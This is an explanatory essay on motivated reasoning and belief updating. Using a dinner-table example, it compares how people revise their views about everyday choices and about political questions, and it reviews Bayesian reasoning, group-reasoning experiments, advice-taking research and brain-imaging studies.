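# How status and group identity affect reasoning: everyday choices compared with political argument

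## What does it mean to update in good faith?

People revise their beliefs all day as they learn new things, and psychologists, political scientists and economists have spent decades studying how well they do it. Much of that work starts from the suspicion that, in politics, evidence sways people much less once a question of fact becomes a sign of which group they belong to or how clever they are. This suspicion rests on a contrast with everyday life, where the same people seem to accept correction fairly easily.

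Suppose four friends are choosing where to eat. Owen suggests a Thai place he has heard good things about. Marta says her sister went last week, waited an hour and sent the fish back. Owen asks a question or two, then drops the idea, and they go to a pizzeria instead. Over dinner they start discussing whether letting citizens carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the murder rate. Marta mentions a study. Owen wants to know who paid for it. Joe has read about another study that found the opposite, and Helen points out, correctly, that it covered only a few states. An hour later all four still hold the views they started with, perhaps a little more firmly.

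Any quarrel over guns is partly about values, but these friends disagree about a fact. The Yale law professor Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, observed that Democrats and Republicans argue harder about how concealed handguns affect the homicide rate than about whether public schools should permit voluntary prayer. But to say that Owen reasoned well about the fish and badly about the guns, we need some idea of how much each piece of evidence should have changed his beliefs.

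### Bayes' rule

Good-faith updating means changing one's confidence in a claim by as much as the evidence warrants, whichever way it points. The usual yardstick for "as much as" is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It starts from a prior belief, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence, and in its simplest form it works with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

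The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Say Owen is 70% confident that the Thai restaurant is good, which makes his odds 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. Good restaurants have bad nights, so he puts the chance of a report like Marta's at 20% if the place is good and at 80% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter. His odds fall to about 0.58 to 1, a confidence of roughly 37%. The same sum in probabilities runs:

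$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{(0.7 \times 0.2) + (0.3 \times 0.8)} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

So Owen should drop his suggestion, and he does. Now suppose Helen has eaten there often and is 95% confident that it is good. If she gives Marta's report the same weight Owen does, her confidence falls to about 83% and she still wants to go. Joe, who heard the story of the fish yesterday, should not change his mind at all, because his prior belief already takes it into account. All three have updated in good faith, though Helen and Joe look stubborn to the others at the table.

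Kahan points out that Bayes' theorem shows how to use a likelihood ratio but not where to get one. Owen could decide that Marta's sister complains about every restaurant she visits. A bad report from her would then be equally probable whether or not the food is good, so the ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 70% without making any arithmetic mistake. The sister may really complain about everything, or the thought may have occurred to Owen only because the restaurant was his idea. Kahan therefore adds the condition that people must weigh evidence by "truth-convergent" criteria, meaning standards that tend towards the truth and do not depend on what they already believe or would like to believe. Most of the biases that researchers look for in political reasoning enter when people weigh the evidence.

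Someone who weighs every item of evidence fairly can still reach a false belief. The essay *Ideological Bayesians* notes that the theorems on which people converge on the truth assume that they update on their total evidence, which no human can do. People have to attend to some questions and ignore others. Its example is a professor whose fans remember his insights and whose critics remember his aggression. If the questions people ask are correlated with what they happen to see, their opinions can diverge in predictable ways even when they update correctly. Good faith, as used here, describes how someone responds to the evidence they have, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief is true.

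### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of what might lead Owen to judge the sister unfairly. It distinguishes two goals people may have when they reason. An accuracy goal is to reach a true conclusion, whatever it is, while a directional goal is to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that both goals affect which memories, rules and strategies people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to produce the answer they want.

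Her evidence for the effect of accuracy goals came largely from experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgments to others. They relied less on first impressions when judging guilt in a simulated murder trial, and less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments made no difference if they had already seen the information, which suggests that the goal changes how people take in evidence and does more than make their answers cautious. Kunda did not think accuracy goals always help. People who lack a better method cannot switch to one by trying harder, and in one experiment those who expected to justify themselves were swayed more by irrelevant details than other people were.

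Popular versions of Kunda's argument tend to leave out the limit on directional goals. People try to assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. When they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall more past successes than failures, and may construct a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she does not notice that she would have recalled different memories if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, called this an "illusion of objectivity".

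*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the two goals as separate quantities, so a person may care a great deal about being right and also badly want one answer. Owen, for example, wants a good dinner and also wants to be the one who picked it. Some writers count both goals as motives and therefore say that all reasoning is motivated. The more common and more useful definition covers only reasoning that a directional goal biases towards the wanted conclusion.

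The goal of motivated reasoning can be almost anything. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning with one specific goal, to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one values. Joe is engaging in it if he comes from a family of hunters and finds fault with Marta's study because agreeing with it would feel like changing sides. Kahan thinks this can even be in a person's interest, since one citizen's opinion about guns changes no gun law but may lose him friends.

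Myside bias is the tendency, whatever its cause, to find and favour arguments for the view one already holds. According to Michel and Peters (2020), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber prefer this term to the older "confirmation bias", which could suggest that people try to confirm any idea that crosses their minds. Mercier and Sperber argue that people can look for counterarguments, as Helen did when she spotted the weakness in Joe's study at once, and have trouble only when the opinion under attack is their own.

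These labels overlap in practice, because someone's group, wishes and existing opinions usually point the same way. Kahan argues that they still differ in principle. In confirmation bias, people weigh new evidence according to what they already believe. In identity-protective cognition, group loyalty produces both the existing belief and the weight given to new evidence, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. Researchers can distinguish these biases by studying a subject on which people have no opinion yet. Kahan cites experiments on the risks of nanotechnology, an unfamiliar topic for most participants. Those who were given information about it split along political and cultural lines more than those who were given none. They had little prior belief to confirm, but their group outlook still predicted the opinions they formed.

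### How researchers look for bias

Nobody can observe a directional goal directly, so researchers infer it from answers. They have three main ways of doing so.

The simplest way to compare partisans is to ask both sides the same factual question. The difference between their answers is the partisan gap. Such surveys can cover whole populations and real disputes, and they reveal patterns that need explaining. Kahan remarks that the evidence on climate change has no logical connection with the evidence on concealed handguns, yet people's positions on the two cluster. But a gap by itself is very little evidence about how people reason. The two sides may have read different newspapers and updated correctly on what they read. Some respondents may also give answers that support their side without believing them, which is called expressive responding. One way to remove the effect of people's history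 is to assign them to new groups. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* describes research on 1,400 Americans, who accepted information more readily when it suited a group that the experimenters had assigned to them.

A second approach keeps the evidence the same but reverses which side it favours. In a classic 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read summaries of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. The methods stayed the same and only the results changed. Both groups rated the research as better when its results supported their view. A variant changes the party cue, a sign that links a claim to a political side. Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 that Democrats and Republicans each liked the same welfare policy more when they thought their own party backed it. In another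 version, Kahan and others showed people a film of a demonstration, telling some that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers with the same cultural outlook disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, depending on which cause they thought the protest was for.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 such experiments with over 18,000 participants. They included only studies that asked people to judge the matched information itself. They excluded studies that measured only general attitudes afterwards, because ordinary updating could explain a change in attitude. People judged information more favourably when it supported their own side's view, with a correlation of 0.245 that was almost the same for liberals and conservatives. The effect is dependable but modest, accounting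 for about 6% of the variation in the judgments.

A reversal shows that people treat similar evidence differently, but not as clearly why they do. When an experimenter flips a study's result from "more murders" to "fewer murders", some readers find the study both more welcome and less surprising, and a surprising result is some reason to suspect the method. Likewise, a party's name on a bill gives readers information about what the bill is likely to do. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that for this reason both versions of the design often fail to isolate motivation, and some critics believe that differing prior beliefs could produce the results without any bias. The experiments in *Of preferences and priors*, with 4,010 participants, partly address this problem. Some participants rated a study's quality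 before learning its result, and their ratings served as an impartial benchmark for the ratings of those who knew it.

The remaining design measures belief before and after evidence. It comes closest to the definition of good-faith updating because it records the change itself, but the change is easy to misread. Kahan imagines an experiment in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all agree that it favours the claim by three to one. One Democrat goes from 33% to 60% and so changes her mind. One Republican goes from 1% to only 3%. The other two Republicans do not move because they had already read the study and taken it into account. On Kahan's figures, the average distance between the parties grows from 38 percentage points to about 55, even though all six people treated the evidence fairly. Asking for opinions beforehand may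 also make people reluctant to admit that the evidence changed their view, since they have just committed themselves on paper.

Better versions of the design state in advance what an unbiased person would do. *Bayesian or biased?*, for example, compares people's final beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark. Such designs need evidence of known strength, and a real study of gun laws has no agreed likelihood ratio. Hutmacher and colleagues remark that it is hard to say what the right rating would be when researchers ask people to rate the strength of evidence on a scale. Another refinement is to study cases where people's wishes and expectations differ. Around the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them evidence. People revised their forecasts more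 when the evidence suited their hopes.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes perhaps the neatest attempt to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs. A participant answers a factual question with the number that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. She then reads a message saying either that the truth is higher than her guess or that it is lower, and judges how likely the message is to be true. Because she considered both possibilities equally likely, a Bayesian in her position would trust either message equally. If she trusts "higher" more because it suits her party, her prior belief about the number cannot explain the difference. Nor can several familiar errors, such as giving a prior belief too much or too little weight, because they affect her trust in both messages equally. Her guess may already reflect what she would like to be true, but her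 greater trust in the message that suits her party is still evidence of a motive.

### Three claims in one contrast

The story of the four friends combines claims that need separate evidence. One is that everyday reasoning is good, so that Owen changes his mind by roughly the right amount when he hears about the fish. The story does not establish this just because he gives way, since he may have overreacted to one bad dinner or given in to keep the peace.

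Another claim is that people reason worse about politics than about everyday choices. The experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled cannot settle this, because they only compared how people judge congenial and uncongenial evidence about politics. People might be just as biased about restaurants they chose themselves. A test of the claim would have to compare political with non-political content using the same people, or at least the same task.

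The last claim is that identity or status causes the difference, and it could be false even if the other two are true. Hutmacher and colleagues regard relevance to a person's identity as the most plausible predictor of how strong motivated reasoning will be, with coffee drinking and party loyalty at different points on one scale. But they also cite signs of similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self. They add that motivated reasoning seems to flourish where information is ambiguous, and evidence about gun laws is much more ambiguous than evidence about a restaurant's fish. The friends would also have found out who was right about the restaurant by the end of the evening, whereas nothing they experience this year is likely to show them who was right about handguns.

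## How well do people reason about everyday choices?

Owen gave up the Thai restaurant after hearing one story about a fish. Mercier and Sperber's well-known theory of reasoning predicts that people will often change their minds like this when someone gives them a good reason. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people and tends to work badly when people use it alone.

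### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

The theory starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, but speakers may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners protect themselves by trusting some speakers more than others and by comparing what they hear with what they already believe. These precautions sometimes make them reject a true claim because it is surprising and comes from someone they have no special reason to trust. A speaker can overcome this by giving reasons. She shows that things the listener already accepts fit her conclusion better than they fit its denial.

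Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin tells her only that she should take line B, she may well ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to take his word about the breakdown, but she can see for herself that a breakdown is a good reason to switch.

If reasoning exists to help people persuade others, the arguments they produce should show a strong myside bias, because they have little use for arguments against their own views. Their arguments should also be rather weak, because it is easier to wait for an objection than to prepare for every possible one. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could reply that hers would be longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the new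 one would fall at rush hour. Martin would waste a lot of effort if he prepared for all of these objections before hearing which one she raises. Mercier therefore describes people as biased and lazy when they produce arguments.

Listeners have different interests from speakers. They don't want to accept a bad argument, but they also lose something if they reject a good one, so they should be demanding but willing to change their minds. Discussion should therefore work best when people disagree, because each person then judges arguments that someone else produced. When everyone agrees, they accumulate reasons that nobody checks, and may become more extreme. Much the same can happen when a person thinks alone about a firm opinion. Mercier adds that people in a discussion must share some incentive, even if only that they all benefit from accurate beliefs.

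The evolutionary part of this is hard to test, and Mercier and Sperber accept that other theories could also explain why people argue well. It is easier to test whether people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 Americans to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with somebody else's answer and explanation, and could change their own answer. But on one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and showed them their real answer and explanation as if they were somebody else's.

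About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they had become stricter and could also tell good arguments from bad somewhat. A second experiment, which checked whether people improve just by seeing a problem again, found a similar rejection rate of 58%.

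But people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so the remaining group had a disproportionate number of bad arguments to reject. The swap also changed both who seemed to have written the argument and which answer the participant was defending. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people become careful when they disagree with a conclusion, whoever argues for it. In a dispute about handguns, the same extra care towards unwelcome conclusions would look like bias. According to the theory, a strict listener will still accept an argument if it is good enough.

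### Four cards and a discussion

The best evidence that people accept good arguments comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

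Most people choose E and 4, the cards that match the vowel and even number in the rule. But only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule. E might have an odd number on its back, and 7 might have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn. The 4 can't break the rule, because consonants can have even numbers too.

Roughly one person in ten solves this task alone. Groups do far better, though how much better varies widely. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists several of the classic results. The largest collection of recorded discussions comes from *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), in which 500 groups, averaging about three people, worked on the task. Each person first answered alone, then chatted online with their group for a few minutes and submitted a new answer.

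| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct in or after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil (1998) | 9% | 70% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and others (2016) | 20% | 63% |
| DeliData, volunteers from a psychology department | 19% | 57% |
| DeliData, paid online workers | 11% | 32% |

The online workers' proportion of correct answers nearly tripled, but they still gained least, perhaps because they cared less about the puzzle. Their conversations were shorter than the volunteers', which Karadzhov and colleagues attribute to the volunteers' greater dedication.

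Groups might improve only because the other members follow whoever sounds surest, which would say little for their reasoning. Trouche, Sander and Mercier examined this possibility with a different puzzle in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people reply that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

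Among 87 Swiss students, 22% gave the right answer to a puzzle with a sound explanation when alone, and 63% did so after group discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of these, one person persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the member who was right was not the most confident. Many students later solved new puzzles of the same kind on their own, which they could hardly have done if they had only deferred to a classmate.

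Some people corrected their answers without a conversation. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave people one short written argument against their answer, with nothing to show how sure its author was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, while none of the 19 who had been right switched to the wrong one. People who had been very sure of their wrong answer changed their minds about as often as those who had been less sure.

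Researchers call this pattern "truth wins", and it can happen even when nobody knows the truth at the start. In 44% of the DeliData groups that reached a correct answer, no member had found it alone, so people must have combined ideas that were each partly right. Different opinions seem to help. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, found that groups whose members began with more varied answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was correct. After accounting for this variety, they found that group size did not help predict improvement. The variety was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may partly explain the result, but it fits the theory's claim that disagreement is useful.

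Even so, groups that reach agreement are often wrong. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, scored 100 of the DeliData groups as a human benchmark for simulated discussions. Everyone ended up choosing the same cards in only 24 groups, and their shared answer was right in 11 and wrong in 13. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, which partly explains why so few groups agreed fully.

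Massolo and colleagues found another limit when they asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether arguments with believable or absurd conclusions were logically valid. Groups recognised valid arguments more often than individuals did (81% compared with 68%), but they were worse at spotting faulty arguments with believable conclusions. When everyone in a group already believes a conclusion, as with many everyday beliefs, nobody has much reason to look for a fault in the argument, and discussion may only add reasons to accept it.

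People can learn from each other without trying to help each other. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), participants worked on the Wason task in competitive auctions, where their incentives could conflict. They learned as much as people in ordinary group discussions, because the auctions pooled information and gave participants feedback through their payoffs. Shared incentives in Mercier's sense may therefore mean only that each person gains from being right.

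People seem not to know how much discussion helps them reason. In the six studies of *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument*, American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and even psychologists of reasoning all underestimated how much group discussion improves performance on the Wason task, including some who had just solved it in a group.

Choosing a restaurant differs from solving a logic puzzle because nobody can prove that the pizzeria is the better choice. Mercier's review reports that discussion also helps with less clear-cut tasks, including medical diagnosis and economic forecasts, although the gains are much smaller than on logic puzzles. Trouche and colleagues note that confidence has more influence when people estimate numbers or answer general-knowledge questions. The Wason groups therefore show that people can reason well when a good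 argument is available and easy to check, but they don't establish that Owen's friends usually do so.

### Taking advice

Research on advice comes closer to such everyday judgments. In the usual experiment a person estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

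Say Helen thinks the pizzeria is 10 minutes away, Joe says 20, and she settles on 14. She has moved 4 minutes out of a possible 10, giving Joe's estimate a weight of 40%. If she has no reason to think that either of them judges distances better, she should move halfway, to 15, because their separate errors will partly cancel out.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from over 17,000 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the advice when they had no sign of its quality, 48% when the description of the adviser suggested that the advice was good, and 32% when it suggested that the advice was poor. So people respond to the quality of a source, as good-faith updating requires, but they tend to favour their own first guess, which psychologists call egocentric advice discounting.

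It may cost less than it seems to. Suppose Helen and Joe make independent errors of the same typical size, with variance $\sigma^2$. If she gives his estimate a weight of $w$, her expected squared error is

$$\left[(1-w)^2 + w^2\right]\sigma^2$$

Ignoring Joe leaves it at $\sigma^2$, and moving halfway to his estimate cuts it to $0.5\sigma^2$. Giving his estimate a weight of 37% cuts it to about $0.53\sigma^2$, which is 93% of the possible improvement. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports an average weight of only 24% in one of its studies, which would give about 73% of the possible improvement. These figures assume that people move by the same proportion each time. Someone who ignores half the advice she gets and accepts the rest in full also has an average weight of 50%, but she gains nothing.

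Knowing little about an adviser can justify some discounting, since a stranger's estimate may be a wild guess, but it can't fully explain why people discount advice. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial and saw confidence ratings, and in one experiment the researchers also told them about their own and the adviser's attributes. Participants listened more to better advisers but still trusted themselves too much, and on average missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

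*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two of researchers' other explanations. The first is that people may stay too close to the first number they thought of. The second is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but usually not for the adviser's. The argumentative theory predicts the second problem, because a number given without reasons is like Martin telling Sarah to take line B without mentioning the breakdown.

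Some evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in dealing with other people's opinions. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people who revise probabilities after seeing new information sometimes give their prior beliefs too much weight and sometimes too little. They consistently favour what they already thought only in research on advice. Good reasons may partly overcome this caution. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a preliminary experimental result in which people's judgments of equally strong arguments did not seem to depend on whether they trusted the source.

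People hold on to their own opinions a little too firmly even on neutral subjects. Studies of advice from political opponents, discussed in the next section, therefore need to find more resistance than this to show that politics has an added effect.

### Where everyday reasoning goes wrong

In 1974 the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family outing in Texas. On a hot afternoon his father-in-law suggested driving to Abilene, 53 miles away, to eat at a cafeteria. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey had doubts but went along, and so did his mother-in-law. They came home hours later, hot and tired after a bad meal, and discovered that none of them had wanted to go. His father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others were bored. Harvey called this the Abilene paradox.

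Each person in the car heard the others agree and reasonably concluded that they wanted to go, but everybody was just being polite. The family shared a goal and had no rival side to defeat, yet nobody made the one argument that would have kept them at home. Owen may have dropped the Thai restaurant for the same reason.

Harvey's story is an anecdote, but psychologists have found similar misunderstandings. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed in the 1990s that students at Princeton believed other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were. According to Karadzhov and colleagues, one known cause of bad group decisions is that people defer to preferences they only imagine others have. Another is that members often don't share information that only one of them has. For example, a group of friends could quickly agree on a restaurant while the one who knows it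 has a new chef says nothing.

Travellers choosing a route don't need to be polite to anyone, and they make the same choice repeatedly. Yet when Shanjiang Zhu and David Levinson used GPS to track drivers around Minneapolis and St Paul, in a study published in 2015, they found that most did not take the shortest path. Some may have had good reasons, such as avoiding a difficult junction. A 2014 strike on the London Underground provided a better test, because it closed many stations for two days and forced commuters to try other routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one in twenty of those affected kept their new route after the strike ended. These commuters could have taken it before, so they had apparently been making a worse journey every day without realising it.

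Feedback had not helped them because it covered only the route they took. A commuter learns each morning how long her usual journey takes, but not how long an untried one would take. The same applies to someone who always eats at the same place. The study suggests that people experiment too little, even when they would benefit personally. It doesn't suggest that people generally choose bad routes, since most of the commuters went back to their old ones.

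Myside bias also occurs in choices that hardly matter. Mercier describes an experiment in which people guessed which of two paintings others would prefer, then chose which reviews to read based on their titles. They tended to choose reviews that seemed likely to favour the painting they had named minutes earlier, even though their guess had nothing to do with their party or profession.

People may even defend choices they did not make. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) describes research in which people picked the more attractive of two photographs and often failed to notice when the experimenter later showed them the other one instead. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues recount a related experiment with moral statements. The experimenters secretly reversed some answers, and more than half of the participants often missed the switch and argued in detail for the opposite of what they had first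 said. People seem ready to defend whatever they take to be their own position, but these participants cannot have held their original opinions very strongly if they abandoned them without noticing.

The better-known claim that people like an option more once they have chosen it needs some caution. In the standard test, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated similarly and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise. But ratings are noisy, and a choice is further evidence of what someone already preferred. As Johansson et al. (2013) explain, the second ratings will therefore tend to favour the chosen item even if nobody's taste has changed.

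Wanting to justify a choice can also make it worse. Mercier cites research on electronic products in which people found it hard to defend buying the one with fewer features at the same price. They often chose the one with more features, which was complicated to use and left them less satisfied. They bore the consequences of their mistake themselves, but when deciding, they looked for the option that was easiest to defend.

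### What makes some choices easier

People reason well about everyday choices in some conditions and fairly poorly in others. A shared goal helps, since people who will all eat the same fish have a reason to want the truth about it. The auction experiments suggest that rivals can do just as well if each profits from being right. Quick feedback helped the bidders, but it didn't stop people from discounting advice, and commuters got daily feedback on the wrong question. Having something to lose from a mistake probably makes people more willing to listen. It may do less to improve their reasoning, because Mercier and Sperber report that even large payments mostly fail to improve performance on reasoning problems.

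People also seem to reason better when they have no audience and no rival side. The DeliData participants chatted with strangers and gave no personal details, so they could drop a wrong answer without embarrassment. People who have to argue for a side in public are less free to change their minds, and debaters can even persuade themselves of the side they were given, as a later section describes. But none of the group experiments here compared people who had an audience or a rival side with people who had neither, so they support this idea only indirectly.

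The larger difficulty is that these features usually occur together, and almost all of them disappear at once when the four friends stop discussing dinner and start discussing handguns. Comparing the two conversations therefore can't show which change made Owen stubborn. To find out, researchers need cases where some of the features are present and others aren't, such as a restaurant critic who has to defend a published review, or two members of the same party who disagree about a local bypass.

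## Do the same people respond less to evidence when the subject is political?

One way to isolate the effect of politics is to challenge the same people on political and nonpolitical beliefs they hold equally firmly. Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one’s political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, did this with 40 people in a brain scanner. They found a large difference, but the two kinds of belief also differed in ways other than politics.

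### Forty liberals and a light bulb

The 40 participants came from the Los Angeles area and described themselves as political people and firmly liberal. Before the scan, they rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7, and Kaplan and colleagues used only statements that a person had rated 6 or 7. Each participant was given eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight non-political ones, for example that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb or that a daily multivitamin improves health. In the scanner, they read each statement again, then read five short counterarguments for ten seconds each, and rated the statement a second time.

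Belief in the non-political statements fell by 1.28 points on average, while belief in the political ones fell by only 0.31. About seven weeks later, the 34 participants who answered a follow-up questionnaire were still 0.75 points below their original ratings on the non-political statements and 0.20 points below on the political ones. More than half of each drop had lasted, which makes it less likely that people had lowered their ratings just to please the experimenters.

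The liberals spent slightly longer on the political counterarguments than on the others, so they don't seem to have skipped them. People who changed their minds more about the non-political statements also tended to change them more about the political ones, with a correlation of 0.52. So how readily someone changes their mind seems to depend partly on the person as well as the subject.

### What the scans add

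Participants had more activity in the default mode network while they read the political counterarguments. This set of brain regions tends to be active when people think about themselves or turn their attention inwards. Kaplan saw the activity as a sign that identity was involved. He told Gersema, in *Which brain networks respond when someone sticks to a belief?*, that to consider another political view, "you would have to consider an alternative version of yourself".

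That may be right, but the scans are weak evidence for it, because each of these regions does several jobs. The default mode network also helps people retrieve memories, and keen liberals probably had more counterarguments to remember about taxes than about light bulbs. Kaplan and colleagues mention this possibility. They also found that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more active for the statements on which people changed their minds least. They suggest that it helped control unpleasant feelings, whereas *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* links the same result to uncertainty.

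The best-known part of the study concerns the amygdala, a brain region that responds strongly to threats. Kaplan and colleagues found that participants with more amygdala activity across all the challenges had changed their minds less about the *non-political* statements. They used those statements because opinions on the political ones had hardly moved. The correlation was 0.36, and with only 40 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6. The researchers did not find more amygdala activity during political challenges than during non-political ones, although a picture caption in Gersema's article says that the region tends to become active when people "dig in their heels about a political belief".

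### Other countries and the other side

A sample of committed liberals can't show whether conservatives behave the same way. Kossowska and Knorr (2026), in *Facts Won't Save Us*, describe a similar series of experiments in Poland. In the studies that Kossowska and others published in 2023, people with strong left-wing or right-wing views read arguments against their positions on political subjects, such as abortion and immigration, and on neutral ones. The two sides did not differ in how much they revised their beliefs, and both revised their neutral beliefs more than their political ones.

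A later series of Polish experiments, from 2025, included people from across the political spectrum. Those near the centre changed their minds most and those at either end least, especially about politics. A control group did an unrelated task instead of reading counterarguments, and their beliefs hardly changed, so the counterarguments seem to have caused most of the change in the other participants. Kaplan and colleagues had no control group, and they had chosen statements with very high ratings, some of which would probably have fallen a little when people rated them again anyway.

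Right-wing participants in the 2025 series were slightly more willing to revise their views than left-wing ones. Kossowska and Knorr suggest that right-wing people in Poland may feel their beliefs are secure and so defend them less, but this explanation came after the results. In the United States, researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid designed two studies together, with 6,181 participants. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity‐of‐the‐right* reports that conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers* adds that in the first study a large step towards conservatism, or towards either extreme, was associated with a change of less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale of updating. Kaplan's results would therefore probably have been much the same with 40 committed conservatives,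 though it is harder to say whether that holds for 40 people who rarely think about politics.

A 2026 conference paper, *Emotion-Driven Belief Updating*, used published research instead of arguments written to persuade. 225 Californian undergraduates read summaries of findings on eight polarizing topics, such as abortion, and four non-polarizing ones, such as artificial sweeteners. They could then choose to read more, either for or against the claim. Students who picked the article opposing their prior belief moved about six points further towards the evidence, on a 100-point scale, than students who picked a congenial article or none. This difference was larger on the polarizing topics, though the researchers did not set out to compare average updating on the two kinds of topic. The students also chose for themselves what to read, and those already open to changing their minds may have been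 more likely to choose the opposing article.

### What else differs between abortion and light bulbs

Kaplan and colleagues matched the political and non-political statements for length, readability and how strongly people agreed with them, but not for importance. Someone can be quite sure that Edison invented the light bulb without caring whether he did, so she can easily give the idea up. If political beliefs are harder to change because they matter to people's identities, importance is part of the explanation and researchers would be wrong to control for it. But beliefs can matter for other reasons too. A useful comparison would include non-political beliefs that people care about a great deal, such as a music teacher's opinion about how children should practise. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the liberals were protecting a political identity or just something they cared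 about.

People who give the same rating can also differ in confidence. The highest rating was 7, so a person who was 95% sure of a statement and one who was 99.9% sure might both have chosen it. Evidence as strong as Marta's report about the fish would lower the first person's confidence to 83%, as it did Helen's, but the second person's only to 99.6%. Both would have updated in good faith, but only the first would be likely to give a lower rating afterwards. If the liberals were surer about abortion than about multivitamins, some of the difference would have appeared even without bias.

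The political and nonpolitical counterarguments may not have been equally good either. Kaplan and colleagues exaggerated or distorted some of them to make them more persuasive. One argument against cutting the American military budget was that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, but it actually had fewer. A politically informed reader might well know this and reasonably ignore the argument, but few people would have had a reply ready when they read that Humphry Davy demonstrated an electric lamp almost 70 years before Edison. Participants who found the counterarguments more credible changed their minds more, but each participant gave one credibility rating for the whole set, so the ratings can't show whether the political arguments seemed weaker.

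Even a sound political argument may have little effect on people who have already heard it, and most committed liberals have heard the main arguments for lower taxes. Surprise seems to matter in politics as elsewhere. In two studies with 704 and 1,073 participants, *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* found that people changed their beliefs more when the evidence was further from what they had predicted.

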